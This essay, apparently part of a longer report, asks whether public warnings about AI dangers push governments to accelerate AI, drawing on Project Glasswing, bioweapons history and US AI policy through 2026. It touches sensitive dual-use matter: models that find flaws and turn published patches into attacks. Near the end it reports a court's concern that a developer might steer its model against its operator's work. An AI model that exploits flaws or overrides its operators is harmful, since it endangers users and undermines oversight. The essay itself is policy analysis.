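Anthropic made a large attempt to give defenders a head start in April 2026. It had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would not release the model publicly for the time being. The company instead gave access to partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, with up to $100 million in free use. In the timeline, this lets defenders start work at T while closing the quickest route for attackers.

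The partners soon found more flaws than people could deal with. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Outside security firms checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious in those projects, and about 91% were real. But maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

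It was still early, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but the number of fixes stayed low. The security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public record in November for *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The record listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

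Those numbers make D look worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German AI news site, points out that the public record covers only open-source software, so it omits any repairs Microsoft or Cisco quietly makes to its own products. In June, Schneier had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details outsiders needed to understand why.

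The partners can fix their own software much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the companies fixing their own code, without having to go through volunteers.

These figures give a rough timeline. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers GLM-5.3 to have matched Mythos Preview, which makes G about five months. D seems to have been shorter than G for Firefox. For much open-source software, D is already longer than seven months, so attackers have had the capability for some time while the flaws remain.

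A repair protects users only after they install it. Anthropic found that its models could turn some published repairs into working attacks, and Epoch AI later found that GLM-5.3 could do so before users had received the update. A repair can therefore help attackers when users are slow to install it, so D should include the months that people take to update their devices.

More staff and better checking can shorten D without a stronger model. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a project run by the software company Red Hat had dealt with 400 open-source flaws by October.

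Exposure also does not necessarily lead to catastrophe. A few weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Lambert wrote that little seemed to have changed, and that even an open-weight Mythos in April would have sped up existing problems without creating a new kind. After a wave of critical vulnerabilities in October, he said he was nervous about this view but largely stood by it.

### Whether defenders need the strongest model

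Anthropic called its model's capabilities another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". This is close to what the backfire argument predicts, which is that a warning about a dangerous capability leads to a demand to stay ahead. In this case, though, the demand came from the company itself, which has a commercial interest in the lead.

A serious argument for being first is that defenders can repair only the flaws they know about, and a stronger model may find flaws that weaker ones miss. If attackers get that model first, or at the same time, they can use those flaws before anyone repairs them. So defenders would need the strongest model before attackers get it, and a country whose developers had fallen behind could not give it to them.

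Mozilla's experience supports this. It found 271 flaws with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, a model only two months older, so it had evidently been missing many flaws.

Other evidence points to a smaller benefit. Anthropic says that many models on general sale can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but found the practical gain in discovering them unclear. Defenders benefit mainly from finding flaws, while attackers also need to exploit them. If maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, a model that finds more flaws only adds to the backlog unless it also writes fixes they can trust.

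A stronger model could also help defenders watch a network and respond to intruders, where having the better AI at the time may matter more than having repaired every flaw. When AI is improving quickly, a six-month lead could be a large advantage. But the advantage has to reach the hospitals and water companies that terrorists might attack. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the company added about 150 organisations to the project, including some in water, power and healthcare, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. Wider access protects more people, but each new user also adds to the risk that the model will leak or be misused.

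Defenders can also use models that are behind the frontier. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack. A critic quoted in the article, Papadatos, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. That is a reason to help hospitals adapt, which a faster national AI programme would not do by itself.

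The case for a lead is therefore strongest for organisations that can act on what a model finds within a few months. The lead they need is over foreign developers, not over terrorists, and the United States already had one in 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Glasswing's partners got their head start because Anthropic chose to restrict a model it already had. A developer that builds models more slowly can make the same choice, provided that no foreign developer builds a comparable model first.

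### Protection against biological weapons

A company can write a fix for a software flaw in days, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. D could therefore be far longer for a biological weapon than for a cyberattack, in which case a lead of four to seven months would cover little of it, and the defender's better AI would not make the disease less contagious.

Some protection does not depend on having the AI first. Screening of DNA orders, which the heads of the AI companies asked Congress to require, works the same way whichever model a customer has used. If it is in place before T, D is zero for every attack it stops. The Federation of American Scientists recommends strengthening it as a durable defence at the point where a computer design is turned into physical material. Screening would not stop an attacker who found a supplier that does not screen orders or who did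 not need to order DNA, so the organisation also wants limits on access to riskier AI tools, better detection of outbreaks and preparation for when prevention fails.

Biological attacks are difficult to detect reliably. BioWatch, an American programme meant to detect them in cities, has had problems with false alarms from microbes that occur there naturally, and these have made people trust it less.

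In August 2026, RAND proposed nine measures, which Axios described in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. They would restrict dangerous information and materials, detect signs of misuse and deter attackers, partly by strengthening public health systems so that an attack would achieve less. Steph Guerra, who led the work, suggested giving only legitimate scientists access to the data most open to misuse, though restricting what is public could slow medical research. She also said that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. If she is right, governments still have time to put much of this protection in place before AI gains those capabilities, and a faster AI programme would shorten that time.

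## What governments did after earlier warnings about weapons

After alarming warnings about new weapons, the United States built the atomic bomb, gave up biological weapons and, in 2003, invaded Iraq. Each case is a partial test of the backfire argument, as long as we also ask what the government would have done without the warning.

### The fear of terrorists and the invasion of Iraq

In October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. Al-Qaeda had attacked New York and Washington weeks earlier. The letters included the words "Death to America" and seemed to show that terrorists now had weapons of mass destruction. Peter Bergen, who has written about al-Qaeda for decades, describes the effect on President Bush's government in a September 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the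 US military academy.

Other news made the fear worse. The CIA learned that Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist before the attacks and claimed to have material for a bomb. Bergen thinks the claim was almost certainly untrue. In November 2001 bin Laden told a journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit.

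In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq because officials believed that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to al-Qaeda. He had no such weapons and no alliance with al-Qaeda. According to Bergen, the invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. The war also helped create the kind of alliance it was meant to prevent, by bringing some of Saddam's former officials together with members of al-Qaeda in a group that set off crude chemical bombs in 2006 and 2007.

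The suspicion about Iraq had some basis. Iraq had run a secret biological programme from 1974 and stockpiled weapons between 1988 and 1991, according to Douglas Lovelace of the US Army War College in his foreword to *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), a study by Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist at the University of Maryland. But officials relied on old facts and unreliable informants.

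It is hard to say how much the fear of terrorists contributed to the war. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, and other senior officials pressed for attacks on countries such as Iraq immediately after September 11, before anyone had opened an anthrax letter. They had worried about hostile states for years and, as a result, had paid too little attention to al-Qaeda. The new fear gave them a stronger argument for what several of them already wanted.

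Officials also issued many of the warnings themselves, so Iraq is an imperfect parallel for outside campaigners who warn a government in the hope of restraining it. In February 2002 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, said that bin Laden had been "pursuing a sophisticated biological weapons research program". A year later he told a Senate committee that bin Laden "has a sophisticated biological weapons capability", and that he had told them so the year before. Leitenberg points out that the second version implies much more. Between the two statements, American forces had searched over 110 sites in Afghanistan, and their commander had reported no evidence that al-Qaeda had made a chemical or biological weapon.

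Bergen trusts the warnings about AI and biological weapons more than the warnings of 2002 because they come from industry leaders and not from politicians, and he does not conclude that governments should ignore them. Company heads do know the technology better than politicians, but they also sell it. The Bush government lacked good evidence, and having different people raise the alarm would not have supplied it.

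### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

Federal spending to prevent and defend against biological attacks rose from $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2001 to $7.2 billion in 2004, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington. The Defense Department's part grew from $734 million to $1.2 billion. The health department's grew from $324 million to $3.7 billion, more than half of the total increase.

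The Center calculated that less than 2% of the money spent since 2001 had gone towards stopping other people from getting the weapons. This supports the third premise of the backfire argument, that governments find it easier to pay for their own programmes than to hold back everybody else's.

The government also spent the money before it had studied the danger carefully. Lovelace writes that it spent almost $30 billion within four years "in the absence of virtually any threat analysis". In 2005, 758 microbiologists complained to the head of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, that its grants greatly favoured germs of interest to biodefence. Its 2006 budget included $1.76 billion for biodefence research and $120 million for influenza, which had killed an average of 36,000 Americans a year. Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism*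 (2006) welcomed Leitenberg's study as an antidote to the alarm, and quoted his charge that people had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the risk for a decade.

Some of the money helped public health. Of the roughly $72 billion budgeted for civilian biodefence from 2001 to 2013, about $60 billion was for programmes that also had other purposes.

The increased funding led to more laboratories. Before the attacks, the United States had five laboratories at the highest safety level, which handle the most dangerous germs. By 2007 it had 15, counting at least one that was still being planned, according to GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress. Laboratories one level down are far more common, and nobody had counted them all. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) reports that the number of laboratories at the two levels registered to work with listed pathogens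 grew from 1,362 in 2008 to 1,495 in 2010.

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) found that the workforce was growing too. It traced the expansion to the search for medical countermeasures after the anthrax letters. Each agency had decided for itself what it needed, and none was responsible for working out the total risk. GAO recommended that the White House put somebody in charge of this. The national security staff refused, and the White House science office later denied that the laboratories had expanded or that the risk had grown.

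GAO replied that every laboratory has some chance of an accident, so each extra one adds to the national risk. If each laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one nationwide would be 12.7% with 1,362 laboratories and 13.9% with 1,495. But if each laboratory also became 9% less likely to have an accident, the national risk would stay about the same. GAO was right that new laboratories add risk, but this doesn't show that the country as a whole had become less safe.

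In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's infectious disease research institute, as its suspect in the anthrax letters case and said he had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself a few days earlier, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that the scientific evidence could not by itself establish where the spores had come from.

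If the FBI was right, the attack that convinced Americans that terrorists had biological weapons came from inside the American biodefence programme. The government had responded to the attack by giving many more people the same kind of access and training. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* notes that high-containment laboratories could make an attack more likely by providing materials or training.

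The fear of terrorists led to some restraint as well as the spending. Until 2002, laboratories had to register only if they sent or received listed pathogens. Congress then required every laboratory that kept or used them to register, and required the FBI to check the people who had access.

The United States did not go back to making biological weapons, but some of its defensive work came close enough to worry Leitenberg. Researchers studying how an attack might work may have to make some of the agent they are defending against. Leitenberg also noticed that the Department of Homeland Security had begun to describe the international ban as a ban on "offensive biological weapons". The treaty does not distinguish between offensive and defensive weapons, and he considered the wording a deliberate attempt to loosen the ban. The department maintained that its work was purely defensive and would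 comply with the treaty. Much of the research was secret, so other governments could not check this, and a suspicious government could use the research as a reason to start its own.

### The warning that al-Qaeda heard

A warning can also backfire by giving ideas to the people it is about. The main evidence for this comes from one of two computers that Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought in Kabul in late 2001 for a total of $1,100. It held nearly a thousand documents, and its main user had been Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy. According to ArtsJournal's (2004) summary of Cullison's account, someone had stolen both computers from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell.

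Pita and Gunaratna give a slightly different origin in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. They write that the seller claimed the computers came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. Both versions depend on the word of someone who was selling stolen computers.

The contents are more convincing. *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details of four years* (Cullison and Higgins, 2001) describes a letter typed on the machine in May 2001. It asked the Afghan commander Ahmed Shah Massoud, an enemy of al-Qaeda, to give an interview to a journalist called Karim Touzani. That September, two men posing as journalists killed Massoud with a hidden bomb, and one carried a passport in Touzani's name.

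On April 15, 1999, Zawahiri wrote to Atif about a book he had been reading on weapons of this kind. He wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons, for all their danger, only because "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its constant worries about how simple they were to make. He suggested finding a specialist to do the work.

Leitenberg connects this to a television appearance by William Cohen, the US defence secretary, in November 1997. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and claimed that that much anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the people there. Leitenberg calls the claim greatly exaggerated. Pita and Gunaratna say only that Zawahiri may have had Cohen in mind, though they mention an allegation that a photograph of Cohen with the sugar turned up in Afghanistan.

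There are other explanations for al-Qaeda's interest. Tenet believed that it began after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Harmouch (2026) describes a longstanding ambition to acquire weapons of mass destruction, which the group's leaders saw as an obligation years before 2001. Bin Laden called it a religious duty in 1998, but that was after Cohen's broadcast, so his statement does not show whether the ambition came first. However, a former member of al-Qaeda testified in an American court that the group had tried to buy uranium in the early 1990s. At most, American officials directed al-Qaeda's existing interest in such weapons toward biological ones.

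The memo is still good evidence for that smaller claim, because Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to credit his enemies with the idea.

The programme that followed had a starting budget of $2,000 to $4,000. As far as Leitenberg could establish, al-Qaeda had not obtained a dangerous strain by the time American forces arrived in late 2001. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the work had been more advanced than analysts had thought, but Leitenberg doubted the reports behind this conclusion. Nobody is known to have died as a result of the programme. If Cohen's warning had an effect, it gave al-Qaeda a reason to seek biological weapons but not the ability to make them.

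Zawahiri was interested in the claim that the weapons were easy to make. Cohen could have asked Congress for vaccines without telling a television audience how little anthrax an attack would take. The memo therefore supports leaving such claims out of public warnings, especially when they are exaggerated, more than it supports saying nothing to governments. People who warn about AI face the same difficulty, because would-be attackers could read the company heads' open letter to Congress too.

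### The letter to Roosevelt

The best-known warning to have led to a weapon is the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Leo Szilard, the physicist who first saw that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, wrote most of it. Two chemists in Berlin had discovered fission the year before. In the letter, Einstein explained that uranium could lead to extremely powerful bombs and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

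Einstein and Szilard wanted the government to move faster, and asked Roosevelt to stay in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore and help find money to speed up the experiments. The government eventually did what they asked, so their warning did not backfire.

Even so, Einstein's letter may not have made much difference. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which began with $6,000 for materials and made slow progress. The large programme came after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practical, and after the United States had entered the war. Without the letter, the Americans would probably have started later, but perhaps not much later.

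The project also continued after the reason for it had gone. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but the rest carried on, and in August 1945 the United States used two bombs against Japan. Szilard had organised a petition to restrain their use. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

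The scientists had helped to start a programme they could not stop, and governments took much longer to limit the weapons than to build them. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, notes that the first bomb took little more than five years to build. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their arsenals only in the 1970s. He attributes the delay to the Soviets' refusal to discuss limits until they had caught up. He thinks China has a reason to negotiate over AI earlier, since it is behind and therefore vulnerable.

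### Giving up biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. His government had concluded that the weapons were of little military use. They act slowly and unpredictably, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Public anger over chemical weapons also played a part, after thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah in 1968.

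Officials also worried that cheap weapons would spread. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that it was not in the United States' interest to develop a weapon that would let much poorer countries kill on a huge scale. Others would learn from American research what was possible and how to do it.

This resembles the fear of terrorists in the backfire argument, since both concern weak enemies getting a powerful weapon. But in 1969 the fear was a reason to stop the research. Weak enemies could not do the research themselves, so a government could delay them by staying out of the field. The same reasoning applies to AI as long as no foreign developer is about to publish a comparable model.

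Britain had already proposed a treaty to ban the weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it did not set up inspections to check that they comply.

The Soviet Union joined the treaty and broke it from the start. According to Lovelace, it built the largest biological weapons programme the world had seen, and outsiders discovered this only between 1989 and 1992. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

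Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, warned Soviet leaders that Soviet biology had fallen behind the West and that new genetic methods could produce better weapons. Some scientists who worked on the Soviet programme later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, even though Nixon had announced his decision publicly.

The United States lost so little by giving up the weapons that it could keep its promise without knowing whether the Soviet Union was keeping its own. In the RAND game's terms, being first was worth hardly more than being second, so the United States had little reason to race even if its rival did.

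### Why the responses differed

| Case | Whom officials feared | Value of the weapon to a state | What those giving the warning wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1939 | Germany | Very high | A faster programme | The atomic bomb |
| United States, 1969 | Countries that might copy a cheap weapon | Low for a nuclear power | An end to the programme | Renunciation and a treaty |
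| Soviet Union, early 1970s | The United States | High, in its leaders' view | New weapons | A secret programme |
| United States, 2001–2003 | Al-Qaeda and Iraq | Low | Defences, or action against Iraq | Biodefence and an invasion |

The United States responded to the threat of anthrax attacks by paying for vaccines and laboratories and attacking a state that it thought might supply terrorists. It did not build its own anthrax weapons, because they would not have stopped al-Qaeda from using anthrax. The two weapons programmes in the table were responses to a rival state.

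That difference is less reassuring for AI. A government can spend heavily on biodefence, such as vaccines, without adding to anyone's arsenal. But an AI model that finds software flaws for defenders can also exploit them, and companies can sell the same model for ordinary work. A government that fears terrorists and spends money on AI to protect people from them could therefore speed up AI directly, which biodefence spending did not do for biological weapons.

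Governments also value AI more as Roosevelt's came to value the atomic bomb than as Nixon's valued biological weapons. Armies and businesses both want AI, so a country that gave it up would lose far more than the United States did when Nixon renounced biological weapons. Campaigners for a pause are asking for the kind of restraint that Meselson wanted, but for a technology that is harder to give up.

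The hydrogen bomb is the closest historical match to the position of people who warn about AI risk. In October 1949, two months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against developing a hydrogen bomb. Most of them warned that it might become a weapon of genocide. In January 1950 President Truman decided to go ahead, after asking his advisers whether the Russians could build one too. The scientists' warning did not persuade him to hold back, but there is little sign that it made him hurry, since he already had the Soviet test as a reason to.

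## How governments have responded to warnings about AI

If warnings about AI make governments hurry, officials who have sped up AI since 2023 should have cited the warnings as a reason, and some should have said they wanted to beat terrorists. Their programmes should also have accelerated after the warnings by more than rivalry with China, the pursuit of profit and ordinary military demand can explain.

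Official documents are only a rough guide to officials' motives. Officials publish plans to win support, so they may leave out a reason that mattered, and a minister can come to believe in AI's power without remembering who first described it. The prediction about speed matters more, because it concerns whether governments would have moved more slowly without the warnings. Nobody can observe that directly, but it helps to look at cases where a government changed course soon after a particular warning, or where the warnings continued and the policy changed anyway.

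### Two presidents and the same warnings

Governments first responded to the warnings of 2023 mainly with oversight. In October of that year President Biden signed an executive order on safe AI. He wanted guidelines for evaluating capabilities that could do harm, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to News From The States. According to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, he also required recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders, and President Trump later renewed this requirement. Days after Biden's order, Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and founded the institute now called AISI. The United States set up a similar institute.

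Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The warnings continued as American policy moved from oversight under Biden to deregulation under Trump, which suggests that the election changed policy more than the warnings did.

Trump had also wanted the United States to lead in AI long before company heads began to warn the public about extinction. In February 2019, during his first term, he signed an order called *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Campaigners were already active by then, so their influence can't be ruled out, but the order shows that the government had its own reasons for wanting AI.

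Politicians who repeat the warnings generally ask for caution. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects 14 public statements, mostly by American politicians. One speaker feared that the race to be first in AI might be "the race to be the first to lose control". None of the speakers asks for faster development, but campaigners chose the quotations and probably left out politicians who drew the opposite conclusion. By November 2026, Congress had passed no law giving the federal government broad power to regulate AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

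### The AI Action Plan

The fullest statement of American policy is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. It opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The White House expects the winner to set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages, and it compares the contest to the Space Race. It promises new drugs, materials and sources of energy, as well as translations of ancient scrolls. The introduction mentions danger only briefly, near the end, where it commits the government to stopping "malicious actors" from misusing or stealing American technology.

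The White House complains that American electricity generation has stagnated while China has expanded its grid. It also wants to counter Chinese influence in international bodies and tighten controls on exports of advanced chips. Ford (2025) describes the policy in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* as an effort to achieve and keep supremacy in the race with China.

The White House warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon create new risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons, and that AI could help malicious actors make pathogens. Terrorists might want such weapons, but neither passage uses the word "terrorists". The White House's remedies are to have CAISI test frontier models and to require institutions with federal research money to buy DNA from suppliers that screen customers and orders. It does not propose faster AI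 development as a remedy for these risks.

The White House comes closer to the backfire argument in one sentence, where it writes that because America leads in AI, the risks in its best models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". This is a sensible reason to value a lead, but the White House uses it to justify testing the models, and the adversaries are foreign states, not terrorists.

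The plan also encourages developers to publish open-weight models. The White House likes them because startups can adapt them, businesses can use them without sending sensitive data to another company, and American models could become the standard abroad. A government that mainly feared terrorists would have been much more hesitant, because terrorists could download the models too.

On loss of control, the White House admits that experts poorly understand how frontier models work and often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It proposes a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on understanding AI systems, controlling them and making them harder to attack. It says this is needed because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. In the plan, the White House therefore treats the problem that alarms campaigners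 mainly as an obstacle to using AI.

Several of the policies could speed up AI development considerably. The White House wants to exempt many data centres from environmental review, make federal land available for them and steer federal money away from states with AI rules it considers burdensome. It also wants the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively". These policies followed years of warnings, but the White House gives competition, growth and military strength as its reasons for them.

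### The Genesis Mission

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order Trump signed in November 2025, created a national programme to use AI in science. The Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers, government data and automated laboratories into one platform, where researchers can train scientific models and run AI agents that test hypotheses. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 problems to work on, in fields including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

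Trump compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, and his order cites that project's urgency and ambition, its part in winning the war and its role in creating the national laboratories that will now do the work. The order does not mention the bomb, and Trump presents AI as a source of discoveries. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence for the backfire argument than it may seem, although people who warn about AI often compare it to nuclear weapons.

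The order refers to a "race for global technology dominance" but does not name China or any other rival, and it does not mention terrorists. It requires cybersecurity, protection of classified information and checks on the platform's users, but has no provisions for an AI system that escapes its operators' control. The order depends on money Congress makes available, so it provided no new funding itself.

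### What followed the warning about Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to hold back Claude Mythos Preview, the model at the centre of Project Glasswing, is a better test of the backfire argument because the warning was specific and clearly dated. If the argument is right, officials who learned that a company had built an unusually good hacking tool should have wanted more such tools quickly.

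About six weeks later the White House was ready to issue an order letting developers submit advanced models to federal agencies for review before release. Trump postponed it on May 21, the day he was due to sign. Ferguson cites a report that David Sacks, the White House's former head of AI policy, had opposed the order. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that. On June 2 he signed a weaker version, which asked some companies to submit powerful new models for a voluntary review 30 days before release.

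The timing suggests that Mythos Preview helped prompt the order, though the White House may have had other reasons for it. If it did, the warning moved the government towards oversight, and rivalry with China then moved it back. The backfire argument predicts instead that the warning itself would make the government move faster.

Few people were available to do the reviewing. Ferguson puts CAISI's budget at $10 million, less than the pay of one senior researcher at a top company. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by an OpenAI co-founder and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in a year. The committee argues that AI rules would help China overtake the United States. Its backers would profit from faster development, so they would have a reason to make this argument even if nobody had called AI dangerous.

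Warnings about misuse have had a clearer effect on the rules for biology. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy to stop high-risk research in the life sciences. The policy covers physical experiments on dangerous organisms designed with a computer, but not most purely computational work. On November 5 the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening. According to the Congressional Research Service, everyone who receives federal money for life sciences must now buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers that check the customer and the order.

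The policy does part of what the heads of the AI companies asked Congress for in June, but they wanted a law that would apply to everyone, and the policy does not cover buyers without federal funding. It also came late. The Center for Health Security had expected an updated screening framework by August 2025, fifteen months earlier. The company heads were not solely responsible for the policy, since officials from both parties had wanted screening before the letter. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* notes that Biden and Trump both made screening a condition of federal funding, and that Trump raised AI's role in securing biological weapons in a speech to the United Nations.

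The new duties fall on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. The government has therefore responded to a misuse warning without speeding up or slowing down AI. The backfire argument tends to leave out this outcome.

### Trump's changing tone in autumn 2026

On September 14, 2026, Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Three weeks later he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but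 that his government opposed robust regulation (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

A president who considers the danger a hoax is not hurrying because he fears it. He could still have learned from the warnings that AI is powerful while rejecting their claims about the danger, which is the most puzzling step in the backfire argument. The name of the task force suggests that he takes very powerful AI seriously, but by September 2026 he had many other sources for the belief that AI is powerful. Company heads had spent years telling him about AI's benefits, and officials could watch the models work.

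The choice of an intelligence chief to run the task force shows that Trump regards AI partly as a matter of national security. He could hold that view whether the task force was meant to guard against AI's dangers or to speed up AI's development, so the appointment is only weak evidence for either side.

The remark about guardrails is more informative because it contains a condition. Trump's position in November was that some limits would be acceptable if they did not reduce the United States' lead over China too much. This is roughly the reasoning in RAND's game, where a government that accepts the danger may still go fast if it expects its rival to do the same.

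The Republican chairs of two House committees showed the same concern in a November 20 report on American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, that use Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, they called the trend a security risk and recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also recommended building up American open models as an alternative. That would reduce the country's dependence on China, but it would also give terrorists access to better models if the American ones outperformed the Chinese ones.

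### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Critics of the campaigners most often point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides then disagreed about how the armed forces could use Claude, Anthropic's model. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted it for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

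On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk. Both announced this on social media, and neither cited a legal authority, as the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine point out in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026). The United States went to war with Iran the next day, using a targeting system that reportedly ran Anthropic's model, Claude.

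The Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one of the designations while it considered the case, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. A California judge had by then blocked the wider government ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI.

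The Washington court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work that the department considered necessary and within the contract. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The full court had not decided whether to do so by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

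The court accepted the Pentagon's fear of an unusual kind of loss of control, in which Claude would obey Anthropic when it ought to obey the Pentagon. The two uses that Anthropic refused to allow, surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, also have little to do with stopping a terrorist from building a biological weapon.

### Whether alarm made officials covet AI

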